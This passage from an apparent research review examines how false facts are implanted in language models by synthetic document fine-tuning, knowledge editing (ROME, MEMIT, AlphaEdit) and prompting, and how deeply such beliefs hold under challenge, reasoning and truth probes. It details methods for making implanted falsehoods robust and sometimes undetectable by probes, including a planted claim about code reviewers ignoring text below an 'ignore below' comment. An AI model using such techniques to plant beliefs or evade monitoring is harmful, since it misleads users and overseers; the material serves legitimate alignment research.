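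To compare the two routes, Ghosh and colleagues test whether the model assigns higher probability to correct strings than to near misses that differ by a single symbol. They don't compare raw probabilities across routes because those depend on the weights and the prompt, which differ between the routes. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

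After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, all 18 models exceeded 0.99. In-context results with up to 32 examples varied a lot, with the Qwen family averaging 0.78 and the Llama 3 family 0.59. Some of the gap between the two methods reflects the smaller number of examples in context, but most models also did worse in context when the number was the same. Only a few, such as Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, came close to their fine-tuned versions. In-context performance also dropped more than fine-tuned performance when the researchers spelled the same language with tokens that the model had rarely seen in pretraining, which fits what Lampinen and colleagues found with nonsense names.

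The team then tested the models on languages with one to five of the grammar rules changed. Fine-tuning no longer outperformed in-context learning, and both methods did acceptably on the language closest to the original but poorly on the rest. As the number of examples grew, the two methods also produced less similar estimates of which strings were likely, so they seem to learn somewhat different things from the same data.

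A string of digits isn't true or false, so none of this is directly about belief, but it helps reconcile the other results. Ghosh and colleagues find that training works better when the test requires more of what the model practised, while Lampinen and colleagues find that context works better when the test requires a conclusion in a form absent from the data. In one of Lampinen's smaller experiments, the model had to apply an invented rule for transforming formulas. Context worked better when there were only a few examples, but adding more hardly helped it, while fine-tuning kept improving. The City 50337 experiment fits less neatly, since the model there answered questions unlike its training data, but it had thousands of data points for each city, all bearing on a single hidden fact.

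Ghosh and colleagues tested only models with up to 13 billion parameters and no chat training. On one natural-language benchmark, fine-tuning also did better on the unfamiliar test, which they attribute to flaws in the benchmark, including the possibility that the models had already seen it. They may be right, but the evidence for a tie on unfamiliar material still comes from artificial languages.

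### Which facts fine-tuning teaches well

Practitioners often say that fine-tuning is good for teaching style and bad for teaching facts. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, began with two experiments that seem to confirm this. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in one of ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, and a second model matched its responses to the right tones 96.3% of the time. When they fine-tuned the same model on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training data ended, it correctly answered only 11% of questions about them.

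However, the two tasks differ in much more than whether they teach a style or facts. A tone is a single piece of information, and the model is trained on it in the same kind of conversation later used to test it. The articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers, and the test uses a different format from the training data. Zhao and colleagues varied these factors separately in about 4,000 experiments.

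Models learned facts about a real person or species roughly as well as facts about an invented one, or about a character they were supposed to play. The format of the training data mattered much more than the subject. Models trained on question-answer pairs did best on nearly every test, and they outperformed models trained on Wikipedia-style articles at filling in blanks in such articles.

Models were less accurate on numbers than on other facts. One model gave a campaign's donor count as 912 instead of 578, which is the right order of magnitude. Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training data grew in proportion.

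Models again had the most trouble using the trained facts. In one example, the model learns that a certain High Commissioner met 107 Australian parliamentarians during his term. The test question is how many meetings a diplomat in that position might realistically aim for, and it doesn't mention him. Models often failed at such questions even if they could state the fact when asked directly, and training on worked examples of this kind of reasoning helped only partly. This is a harder problem than the one in Dai's experiments, where the question names the entity. A fact stated in the prompt is already in context, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can bring in a trained fact only if something in the question leads it to recall that fact.

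These results can't show how much better context is than fine-tuning, because Zhao and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five with the facts in context, so context scores 100% by design. The filter does ensure that the questions were answerable, so the failures are due to fine-tuning.

The cake experiment used far more text than Zhao and colleagues did, so SDF may not be as hopeless as these findings suggest for article-like documents and implanted numbers. Zhao and colleagues used about 10,000 characters per fact, or perhaps 2,500 tokens, whereas the cake documents came to some 20 million tokens about a handful of related claims. The cake documents also spelled out the claim's consequences, so much of the reasoning was already in the text. This is close to Lampinen's remedy of adding inferences to the training data, but on a far larger scale.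 A fair test of what such a model infers therefore has to ask for something that none of its 40,000 documents spelled out.

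## Editing a single fact in the weights

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) used about 20 million tokens to teach a model one false claim about cakes, while knowledge editing needs only a sentence. Knowledge editing represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Lionel Messi", "plays for" and "FC Barcelona", and calculates a change to the weights that replaces the object with another, such as "Inter Miami". If this worked as intended, developers could correct a model one fact at a time without changing anything else.

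### A layer as a store of keys and values

The most widely used editing methods first locate where a model retrieves a fact, then change the weights there. To locate it, researchers use causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "Lionel Messi plays for" and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of Messi's name, which usually destroys the right answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one token, in one layer or a few neighbouring layers. Measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers.

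In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found that restoring activations helped at the end of the prompt in the upper layers, where the model is about to produce the answer anyway. It also helped at the last token of the subject's name in the early to middle layers, mainly in the small neural network that updates each token's vector. Editing methods target this second place. The best layers to edit overlap with those layers but don't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose theirs by trial.

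The small network ends by multiplying a vector $k$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adding the result, $v = Wk$, to the token's vector. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) explains that editors treat $W$ as a store in which the key $k$ stands for the subject and the value $v$ holds what the model retrieves about it. To edit a fact about Lionel Messi, they compute $k$ by averaging the vectors that reach $W$ at the last token of "Messi" when various texts precede the name. They then use gradient descent to find a new value $v^*$ that makes "Inter Miami" probable after "Lionel Messi plays for", and change $W$ so that $k$ produces $v^*$.

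Many changes to $W$ would do this. ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, picks the one that least disturbs the outputs for other keys. Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys collected from ordinary text, and let $C = K_0K_0^\top$. Minimising $\lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert^2$ subject to $(W+\Delta)k = v^*$ gives

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one. For any other key $k'$, the output shifts by $v^* - Wk$ multiplied by

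$$\frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

This factor is 1 for Messi's own key and close to 0 for most unrelated keys. In effect, the edit makes Messi's name push the model towards "Inter Miami". It adds no corresponding push from "Inter Miami" towards Messi, so there is no obvious reason for the model to now list him among that club's players.

MEMIT, from 2023, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. With the keys as columns of $K$ and the required changes $v^* - Wk$ as columns of $R$, it balances fitting the new facts against disturbing the old ones:

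$$\Delta = RK^\top(\lambda C + KK^\top)^{-1},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ protects the old facts more.

Both methods are now mainly baselines for newer ones such as AlphaEdit (2025), which did poorly when Slocum and colleagues tested its edits for belief depth. AlphaEdit adds a matrix $P$ that projects onto directions the old keys don't use, so that $PK_0 = 0$:

$$\Delta = RK^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + KK^\top P + I)^{-1}.$$

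The columns of $K_p$ are the keys of earlier edits, which the update is also meant to preserve. The identity matrix $I$ keeps the update small. Since $\Delta K_0 = 0$, the layer's output for the sampled old keys doesn't change.

### Ripple effects

Changing one fact usually means that others should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these changes the ripple effects of an edit. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, draws on the database Wikidata and contains several thousand edits, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions each.

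One example from Park, Kim and Jo gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows what each of the six criteria requires in this example and the scores they report for 100 single edits about well-known subjects.

| Criterion | What it requires after the Prince edit | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | 0.210 | 0.188 |
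| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 0.482 | 0.256 |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | 1.000 | 0.131 |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 1.000 | 0.074 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same | 0.597 | 0.220 |

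AlphaEdit is much better than MEMIT at applying an edit when the subject goes by another name and at preserving the subject's existing siblings. But it rarely gets the logical consequences right, and neither method got any Compositionality II questions right, such as the one about the founder of Paisley Park Records. That question never names Prince, which may explain the failure. The model would have to work out who founded the label before reaching the edited layers, or the key that triggers the edit would appear too late.

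The Prince edit also leaves some facts undetermined. If Carminowe and Prince are brothers, they probably share parents, but the edit doesn't specify whose. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, point out that a new sibling relationship allows two incompatible updates, because either person could take on the other's father, depending on which family adopted whom. Cohen and colleagues use Prince's mother as an example of a fact that must not change, yet one of their rules for generating test questions assigns a person the mother of their new sibling.

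### Editing against stating the fact

Cohen and colleagues compared editing the weights with putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". Prompting worked best overall, beating ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on Llama. But with new facts about well-known subjects in the prompt, GPT-3 got only 31% of the logical-generalization questions right, partly because it often declined to answer.

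*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) compares methods under one protocol. It tests 100 RippleEdits edits on Qwen2.5-7B, using the same subjects for each method and checking that each edit was applied. In the retrieval condition, software looks up the new fact and places it in the model's context. "Propagation" covers facts that should change, and "preservation" covers facts that shouldn't.

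| Method | Overall | Propagation | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval into context | 0.438 | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.168 | 0.206 | 0.093 |
| No edit at all | 0.152 | 0.043 | 0.372 |
| ROME | 0.145 | 0.165 | 0.107 |

ROME scored slightly lower than the unedited model. It carried some edits over to related facts, but it damaged enough of the facts it should have kept to cancel the gain. For the same reason, AlphaEdit's overall score was barely higher than the unedited model's. On GPT-J, an older model, both editors beat the unedited model (0.141 for AlphaEdit and 0.131 for ROME, against 0.074), but retrieval again scored much higher, at 0.396.

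With only 100 edits, small differences between these scores are not reliable, and Singh did not run MEMIT. But retrieval leads by a wide margin on both models, and Singh had no obvious incentive to favor it, since the paper's own editing method also scored below retrieval.

Scores from different papers are much harder to compare. Cohen and colleagues count only successful edits, and only test questions whose original facts the model knew before the edit. In an invented example, a method succeeds on 40 of 100 edits and handles the subject's other names in 36 of those 40. It scores 90% by their rule, but 36% if every requested edit counts. The rule makes sense for studying what follows from a successful edit, but it hides how often editing fails.

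The score also depends on which other facts are edited along with the main one. Dong and colleagues report 18.6% on logical generalization for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, report 58.3% for the same method and criterion on a model of the same size, but they also gave every method a set of neighbouring facts to edit, including likely consequences of the main edit.

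Dong and colleagues got a similar improvement, from 18.6% to 58.7%, by adding the consequences of each edit. They derive these consequences with logical rules, such as that a person's mother is usually their father's spouse, and edit them into the model alongside the original fact. Lampinen and colleagues applied the same remedy to fine-tuning, and it has the same drawback here as evidence of belief. Adding the consequences also lowers MEMIT's success rate on the original facts from 99.8% to 90.0%. Facts about one subject share nearly the same key, and a matrix can't map one key to two different values.

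The benchmark has another weakness that makes editing look worse than it is. Some questions depend on a second fact from Wikidata that the model may not have learned. If the edited fact is that someone graduated from a certain university, and the model is wrong about which city the university is in, it can reason correctly from the edit and still be marked wrong.

### How much of an edit survives realistic testing

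Editing papers often report success rates near 100% on the edited fact itself. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tried to reproduce this on questions that a model got wrong before editing, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married. The average success rate was about 96% on the usual editing tests but 38.5% on ordinary question-answering tests.

Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing. The test supplies the correct beginning of the answer at every step, so a model that starts with the wrong first name still gets "Horacio" as its context when it has to produce "Coppola". The usual tests also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors the model would have made after that point. They reuse the exact prompt from the edit and give credit for partly correct answers. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference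 Optimization* (2026) likewise treats free generation as a core measure because teacher forcing overstates what an edited model can do.

However, the 38.5% is an average over six quite different methods. On the same model, ROME got 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while GRACE, which stores corrections in a separate memory, got 1.2%. On Llama 3 8B, ROME reached 69.1%, so a single edit with an older method succeeds more than half the time. Yang and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit.

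Making many edits in a row is harder. In Yang's experiments, the average success rate was about 10% after 1,000 edits. *ALOE* (2026) reports that, on a standard benchmark, ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their edits in sequences of up to 1,301.

AlphaEdit handles this better but still damages other facts. When Park, Kim and Jo made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time, MEMIT retained none of them and AlphaEdit retained 96.5%. But the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the right answer for only 16.5% of similar facts about other subjects, all of which it had answered correctly before. AlphaEdit's projection gives no guarantee for keys outside its sample. Their own method, SUIT, removes the parts of a key that many subjects share and confines the new value to two directions. It retained 99.6% of the edits and 71.9% of the similar facts, so some of the damage comes from particular methods rather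 than from editing itself.

Even when an edit succeeds, the model may not treat the new statement as a fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited a model to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language was English instead of French. The edited model completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When the team used the negated sentence for the edit, the model also completed the positive version with "English". All nine methods they tested failed on negated queries across four datasets, and all did much worse when the model was asked whether the edited statement was true or false.

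Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit merely links "Darrieux" to "English". They compare this to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an input flips a model's output. The equations make this plausible. The model processes text from left to right, so its vector at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. By then the edit has already pushed towards "English", and only later computation could reverse the push.

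Small language models are often bad at negation, so the first result counts against editing only if the same models handle "is not" correctly for facts learned in pretraining. The drop on true-or-false questions is better evidence, because a model that can use a fact should be able to confirm it. Edited models, like fine-tuned ones, are also better at recalling a new fact than at using it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-2 XL, edited with ROME, answered 61.5% of direct questions but only 12.5% of those that needed a second step.

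### What should a changed fact change?

Some of these tests assume there is a correct way to revise a model's other beliefs after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that often there isn't one, or at least that nobody knows what it is. Editing papers say an edited model should remain logically consistent, but philosophers have studied how to revise beliefs consistently for decades, under the name of belief revision, without agreeing on a theory.

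Part of the difficulty is that a new fact can contradict what a model believes without settling what it should believe instead. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else, so it's unclear what probability the model should now give to Obama being American. The philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for the possible world most similar to ours, but in many cases it's unclear which world that is. The same problem arises with more ordinary edits. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there is little reason to prefer any one of the many other possible homes.

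The right conclusion also depends on what else one believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about ravens. Suppose every raven you have seen is black, and only one object in the world remains unseen. If that object is a green apple, you can be sure that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, seeing the apple gives you almost no evidence that they are. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation if they disagree about how many objects remain unseen. An edited model that gives a surprising answer may have revised its beliefs badly, or sensibly from an unusual starting point. Researchers would have to check the model's background beliefs to tell which, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing work that had done so.

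Finally, an edit comes without explanation. "The Space Needle is in London" could mean that someone moved the tower, that it was never in Seattle, or that London has a building of the same name. A person who heard this would want to know who said it and why.

This argument can't excuse every failure. Siblinghood is symmetric in any possible world, and Prince and Prince Roger Nelson are the same man. To find out what happens when the right answer is known, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate it. They trained a small language model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences generated from Wikidata facts, in which some properties make others more likely. Where people studied, for example, affects their probable occupation. A Bayesian model trained on the same sentences then supplied the rational answer:

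$$p(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid \text{person}).$$

An edit to someone's school changes the last term, and the formula gives the new probabilities for that person's job. In one case, changing Grace Stone Coates's school to San Salvador University should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model learned the new school but kept the old job. Across all cases where an edit should have changed a related answer like this, the model got the edited fact right every time but the consequence right only 1% of the time. The team edited with a rank-one adapter rather than ROME, citing evidence that the two perform similarly.

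But even this standard is open to dispute. The formula predicts a person's job only from their school, so a sentence that directly states Coates's job counts no more than a sentence about the job of any other student there. Someone who had read several times that she was a producer might reasonably conclude that a producer had studied in San Salvador. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that one could choose a different Bayesian model. So the 1% shows that the edit stayed local, but not that the model was irrational to keep the old job.

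The same objection applies to facts stated in context. "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's brother" doesn't specify who their parents are any more than an edit does. But a prompt can include an explanation, and a model that reads it can leave the question open. Cohen and colleagues examined Llama's wrong answers and found that it had declined to answer in 71% of these cases when the fact was in the prompt, compared with 45% after a ROME edit. The benchmark counts "unknown" as a failure, even though it may be the best answer to a question that the new fact doesn't settle. Hase and colleagues add that a chatbot should sometimes doubt what it reads, since users will tell it false things, whereas developers usually want an edit to succeed whatever the model believed before.

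SDF answers more of the objection because its universe context describes one particular alternative world. In the Prince example, the author could decide that Carminowe was born to Prince's parents and grew up with another family. The documents would state this, give sources for it and mention its consequences. Most questions about parents would then have a correct answer, so a researcher could grade the model on them.

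However, the author did this revising, with help from the language model that writes the documents. The original problem returns for any question the documents don't cover. If they don't say whether Carminowe played on Prince's records, no answer from the trained model is clearly right. This makes it hard to write fair test questions about claims that conflict with much other knowledge. Hase and colleagues give the example of a moon made of cheese, which would raise the question of what the Apollo missions really brought back.

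This advantage comes from the amount of detail, which a prompt can also provide. Slocum and colleagues' system prompts could describe the baking world at length too. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit can't use such a description directly, because they need a prompt and a target answer for each change. Someone would first have to break the alternative world into separate facts, and many of those facts would conflict because they share the same keys.

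## How deep an implanted belief goes

A model whose system prompt describes an alternative world in detail will often answer as though the description were true. Slocum and colleagues tested whether such a model believes the description, and whether editing or training a model instills belief more effectively. For each of 24 false facts, they prompted one copy of Llama 3.3 70B, edited another with AlphaEdit and trained a third by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). They ran the same tests on all three and on the unmodified model.

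The facts fall into four classes, according to how much the model already knows that counts against them. The "cutoff" is the date the model's training data ends.

| Class | Facts | Examples | What counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law; the Berlin Wall was a Western hoax; cakes bake at 450 °F | Basic knowledge of the world |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane; small children dream only in black and white | Specialist knowledge |
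| Before cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022; the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf | Some news reports |
| After cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |

The egregious class is broad. A wrong oven temperature belongs to it, and so does the claim that honeybees can break the sound barrier.

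The after-cutoff class is the least informative. The team took surprising real events and implanted versions in which they hadn't happened. Without knowledge of the events, those versions are often more plausible, so the unmodified model already scored high. On open questions, it also declined to answer about half the time, compared with about a fifth for the trained model, and the scores cover only the answers the models gave. The published list of facts seems to give the true version of one event, the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, so it isn't entirely clear what the team implanted for that event.

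The comparison was fair to prompting. For each fact, the team picked the best of 20 persuasive prompts. They also tried pasting in the whole universe context, and using a fake chat history in which 8 of 20 earlier exchanges endorsed the claim, but neither worked as well overall as the best persuasive prompt.

### Putting the fact to use

On practical tasks, such as writing the smart-oven code, the prompted and SDF models both acted on the false fact at a high rate, unless the fact was egregious. Both also used it when answering questions about its consequences and when making Fermi estimates (rough calculations of an unknown quantity). The edited models mostly didn't. Claude 4 Sonnet graded every answer, and the scores exclude answers it marked ambiguous.

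In one question about consequences, a university committee is deciding whether finance students should study psychology. A model given the claim about Fibonacci ratios should answer yes, because the claim implies that trading is partly unconscious habit. The prompted and SDF models both answered yes. They cited the same fictional research and hedge fund, and their published answers match almost paragraph for paragraph. The edited model gave arguments for both sides and never mentioned Fibonacci.

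The Fermi estimates are harder to interpret. Asked for the yearly tuition revenue of programmes combining psychology and finance in the north-eastern United States, the SDF model estimated $66 million, the prompted model $23 million and the edited model $23.4 million. The prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci effect as a reason for growing interest in such programmes, but its figure is almost the same as the edited model's, which left the effect out. The SDF model's figure is higher because of larger classes, higher fees and an unexplained $12.7 million from research partnerships, none of which follows from the implanted claim. Since the judge considers the reasoning as well as the number, a model can apparently score on this test by mentioning the fact without using it in the calculation. A better example is the gravity claim, which is relevant to how likely astronomers are to find planets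 around other stars and changed the trained model's estimates of that likelihood.

The documents were all in English, but both the SDF models and the prompted models gave the false answer just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because Claude first had to break each universe context into separate edits, and the team found no good way to word them. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is compact but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding "2022 Kansas abortion" identifies it, but the key vector at the end of the subject then also encodes those words, so the edit is tied to that phrasing more than to the vote itself. Making many more edits per claim didn't reliably help. Edited models often learned one aspect of a story but not the rest.

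### Holding on under challenge

So far the prompted and trained models look alike. They come apart when someone questions the fact.

The team warned each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, and told it to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Across the 24 facts, this warning lowered the SDF models' scores only slightly but lowered the prompted models' scores a great deal. One of the facts concerned a Kansas vote in August 2022, when 59% of voters rejected an amendment called "Value Them Both", which would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In the implanted version, voters passed a "Value the Unborn" amendment by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the SDF model repeated the 52–48 result and the six-week abortion ban that supposedly followed, while the prompted model gave the true outcome and the amendment's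 real name.

Asking the models to find the error in a passage gave a similar result. Both were shown a false account of the vote and told that a different model with some false beliefs had written it. The SDF model quibbled about whether courts were still blocking the six-week ban, then confirmed that the amendment had passed. The prompted model corrected the outcome of the vote. For the most implausible facts, though, SDF models could often find the falsehood too.

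In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns attacking the claim. The SDF model defended the Kansas result by citing high turnout in conservative rural counties, a detail from its universe context. The prompted model resisted at first, then conceded that its account was "problematic", though it never stated the real result. The debates generally followed this pattern, but the published one isn't a very hard test. Claude mainly argued that a 52–48 vote is too narrow to change the law so quickly, but a narrow vote doesn't contradict a quick change. Someone who knew for certain that the amendment had passed would also dismiss that argument.

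When the team pointed out true facts incompatible with an implanted claim, the SDF models usually reconciled the two, often by appealing to a "nuanced understanding". Surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses also made no difference, which counts against the idea that training had only taught the models a stock answer to a familiar question.

I find none of these as telling as the test with harmful consequences.

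In this test, a wrong answer would do real damage, so a model that is only pretending to believe a falsehood has a good reason to drop it. The comparison model was instructed to pretend that the false fact was true. When harm was at stake, it gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model on subtle and before-cutoff facts. The SDF model kept giving the false answer, as one would expect if it took the answer to be correct.

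Sutradhar and Roger found the same ordering in a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They trained 25 SDF models, each on a different fact, and had a user ask whether the model was sure and then cite authoritative sources that contradicted the claim. The SDF models kept their claims more often than a model given the claim only in its prompt.

Egregious facts are the exception. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Similarly, neither prompting nor SDF did well on egregious facts in the team's Context Comparison test, where a model sees the true and false universe contexts side by side and picks the more likely one.

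It is hard to say what the gravity model believes. The true law evidently survived the training, and which law the model uses depends on whether the question calls for calculation or judgment. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* doesn't treat this as specific to SDF.

This 2025 paper argues that whether a belief shifts with the context probably depends mostly on the belief's content, and much less on how the model acquired it.

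### Thinking for longer

A model that reasons before answering has more opportunity to notice that an implanted fact is wrong. To test this, Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, and made it think longer in four ways. They asked for up to 30 steps, asked for increasingly rigorous analysis, told it to imagine spending anything from five seconds to a working day on the question, or forced it to use an exact number of tokens. In every version, they told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether that knowledge contradicted other facts.

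None of this consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. In one answer about cakes, Qwen recalled that 350 °F is common advice, compared it with 450 °F and settled on 450 °F. Qwen switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches tended to be towards the truth when the implanted fact was egregious, and towards the falsehood when it was more plausible.

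The team tested reasoning only up to about 1,200 tokens, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. Current models reason productively for far longer, so the result may not carry over to them. The team's explanation is that training a model to reason may reward it for solving problems without giving it practice in doubting its assumptions. If so, a developer who trained for that kind of doubt might get a different result.

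### What the probes find

Standard truth probes don't distinguish prompted models from SDF-trained ones. In both, the probes tended to classify the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the implanted claim was among the most egregious. Adding the warning about false fine-tuning lowered the prompted models' scores more than the SDF-trained models'. The internal difference between prompting and training, like the difference in behaviour, therefore appears when the models are challenged.

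These scores depend somewhat on format. When the team replaced multiple-choice answers with short chat exchanges, the probe also rated many false claims as true in the unmodified model, which suggests the probe works less well on chat text.

A stricter test asks whether any direction in the activations can separate implanted falsehoods from truths. To find out, Slocum and colleagues trained what they call adversarial probes, whose training data includes implanted facts with correct labels:

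1. Implant 20 false facts and 20 true facts in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of documents for both.
2. Add 20 subjects on which the model has had no extra training.
3. Train a probe on true and false statements about 59 of the 60 subjects.
4. Test it on the remaining subject, and repeat until every subject has had its turn.

Because true facts are implanted too, the probe can't succeed just by detecting recent or machine-written training material. If it still labels an implanted falsehood as false, something in the activations distinguishes that falsehood from the truth.

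The probes detected most of the falsehoods. They detected all the egregious and subtle ones and two of the five before-cutoff events, but missed the other three and all five after-cutoff events. Only SDF produced beliefs that the probes missed. Leaving the implanted true facts out of the probe's training made the before-cutoff events easier to detect, but some still passed as true.

A model may still believe an implanted fact that the probe can pick out. To see what the probe was using, the team compared it with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. Some of these features responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to things being normal and unsurprising. The synthetic documents contain many more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly be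 detecting that a claim sounds surprising. This emphasis on surprise also makes implanted facts easy to find in conversation, because an SDF model will often reveal them when asked whether it has any surprising beliefs.

### Why some beliefs go deeper

Models scored substantially higher on practical tasks, consequences and estimates when their training documents were more varied. Slocum and colleagues compared sets of 40,000 documents generated from different numbers of prompts, up to 20,000, with paraphrases as the least varied set. They conclude that varied documents force the model to connect the claim with the rest of its knowledge. However, as with the inferences that Lampinen and colleagues added, the varied documents may simply have spelled out more of the answers.

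The evidence that consistency and directness matter more than realism comes from an experiment with flawed documents. These documents contradicted the universe context, hinted vaguely at the claim and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude fixed one kind of flaw at a time, and the team compared the results.

Attributing the claims to real experts, invented experts or nobody made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered some scores, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

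Labelling every document as false reduced belief in egregious facts but barely changed belief in more plausible ones. In one version, the team put a line at the top of each document explaining that someone had "inserted [it] into LLM training data to make them believe something false". In another, the line called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The model readily recognised such documents as false when asked about them. A likely reason the labels didn't do more is that next-token training requires a model to predict what a document contains whether or not the document deserves trust, and knowing that it is fake doesn't make "450" any less likely to be the next word.

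The amount of text needed depends on the claim. Models usually started to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and belief in egregious claims kept increasing with more. For plausible claims, repeating a small set of documents many times also worked. But for the egregious claim that code reviewers skip everything below an "ignore below" comment, training on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, for the same total amount of training, reduced belief on open questions from 80% to 50%.

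Across three model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted facts stayed level or rose with model size. Training models beforehand on paraphrases of a blog post describing SDF didn't protect them from it.

The remaining factor is the model's prior, the probability it assigned to the claim before training. Slocum and colleagues measured this in two ways: by the log-probability that the unmodified model gave the false option in a two-choice question, and by the model's rating of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10. They compared each measure with the success of SDF across the 24 facts.

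| Test after SDF | Correlation with log-probability | Correlation with own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Two-choice questions | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Warning about false fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Context Comparison | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Finding the falsehood in a text | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The charts label these numbers $r$, but the caption calls them $r^2$. If the labels are right, the prior accounts for at most about 40% of the variation in the log-probability column, since $0.64^2 \approx 0.41$.

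The model's own rating of a claim predicts most of the results poorly, but it predicts them well for the two tests that ask the model to evaluate a written account. This fits the gravity model's behaviour. Perhaps rating a claim and criticising a text both draw on an explicit judgment that SDF changes less than it changes ordinary answers. This explanation is tentative because the data cover only 24 facts.

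### How far a belief spreads

A person who came to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F would also change their mind about some related matters, such as how quickly ovens wear out. A probing experiment on two smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, tested for such changes directly. The three false claims were that cakes bake at 450 °F, that a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024, and that the results of arithmetic depend on location. Each claim had 20 statements that it makes more likely, 20 negations of those statements, and 20 unrelated statements. The table gives the average probability of truth that the probe assigned before and after SDF.

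| Claim | Model | Claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cakes | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Arithmetic | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Arithmetic | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

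The claim itself always became more probable. In the 3B model, the related statements also became more probable, but so did some unrelated ones, so part of this spread was indiscriminate. In the 8B model, the unrelated statements changed less, and in two of the three cases the related statements didn't become more probable at all.

The probe is a rough measure here. Before any training of the 3B model, it assigned a probability of 0.68 to the claim that arithmetic varies by location. In the same model, its average probabilities for the dwarf-planet statements and their negations add up to 1.20, whereas coherent beliefs would add up to 1.

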